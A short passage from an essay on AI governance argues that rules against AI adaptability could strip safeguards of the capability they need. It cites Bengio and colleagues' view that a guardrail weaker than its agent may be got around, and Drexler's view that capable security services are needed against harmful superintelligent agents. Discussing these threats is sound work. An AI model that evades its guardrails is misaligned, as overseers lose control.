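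Limits on adaptability could make this worse if they applied to the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it constrains, or the agent may find a way around it. Drexler thought a well-prepared world could withstand even superintelligent agents with harmful aims, but only if it had security services of comparable ability. Both proposals therefore need some systems that can handle new kinds of attack. A rule restricting AI's goals and powers to act could still allow such systems, but a rule against adaptability would remove them from every organisation that obeyed it.
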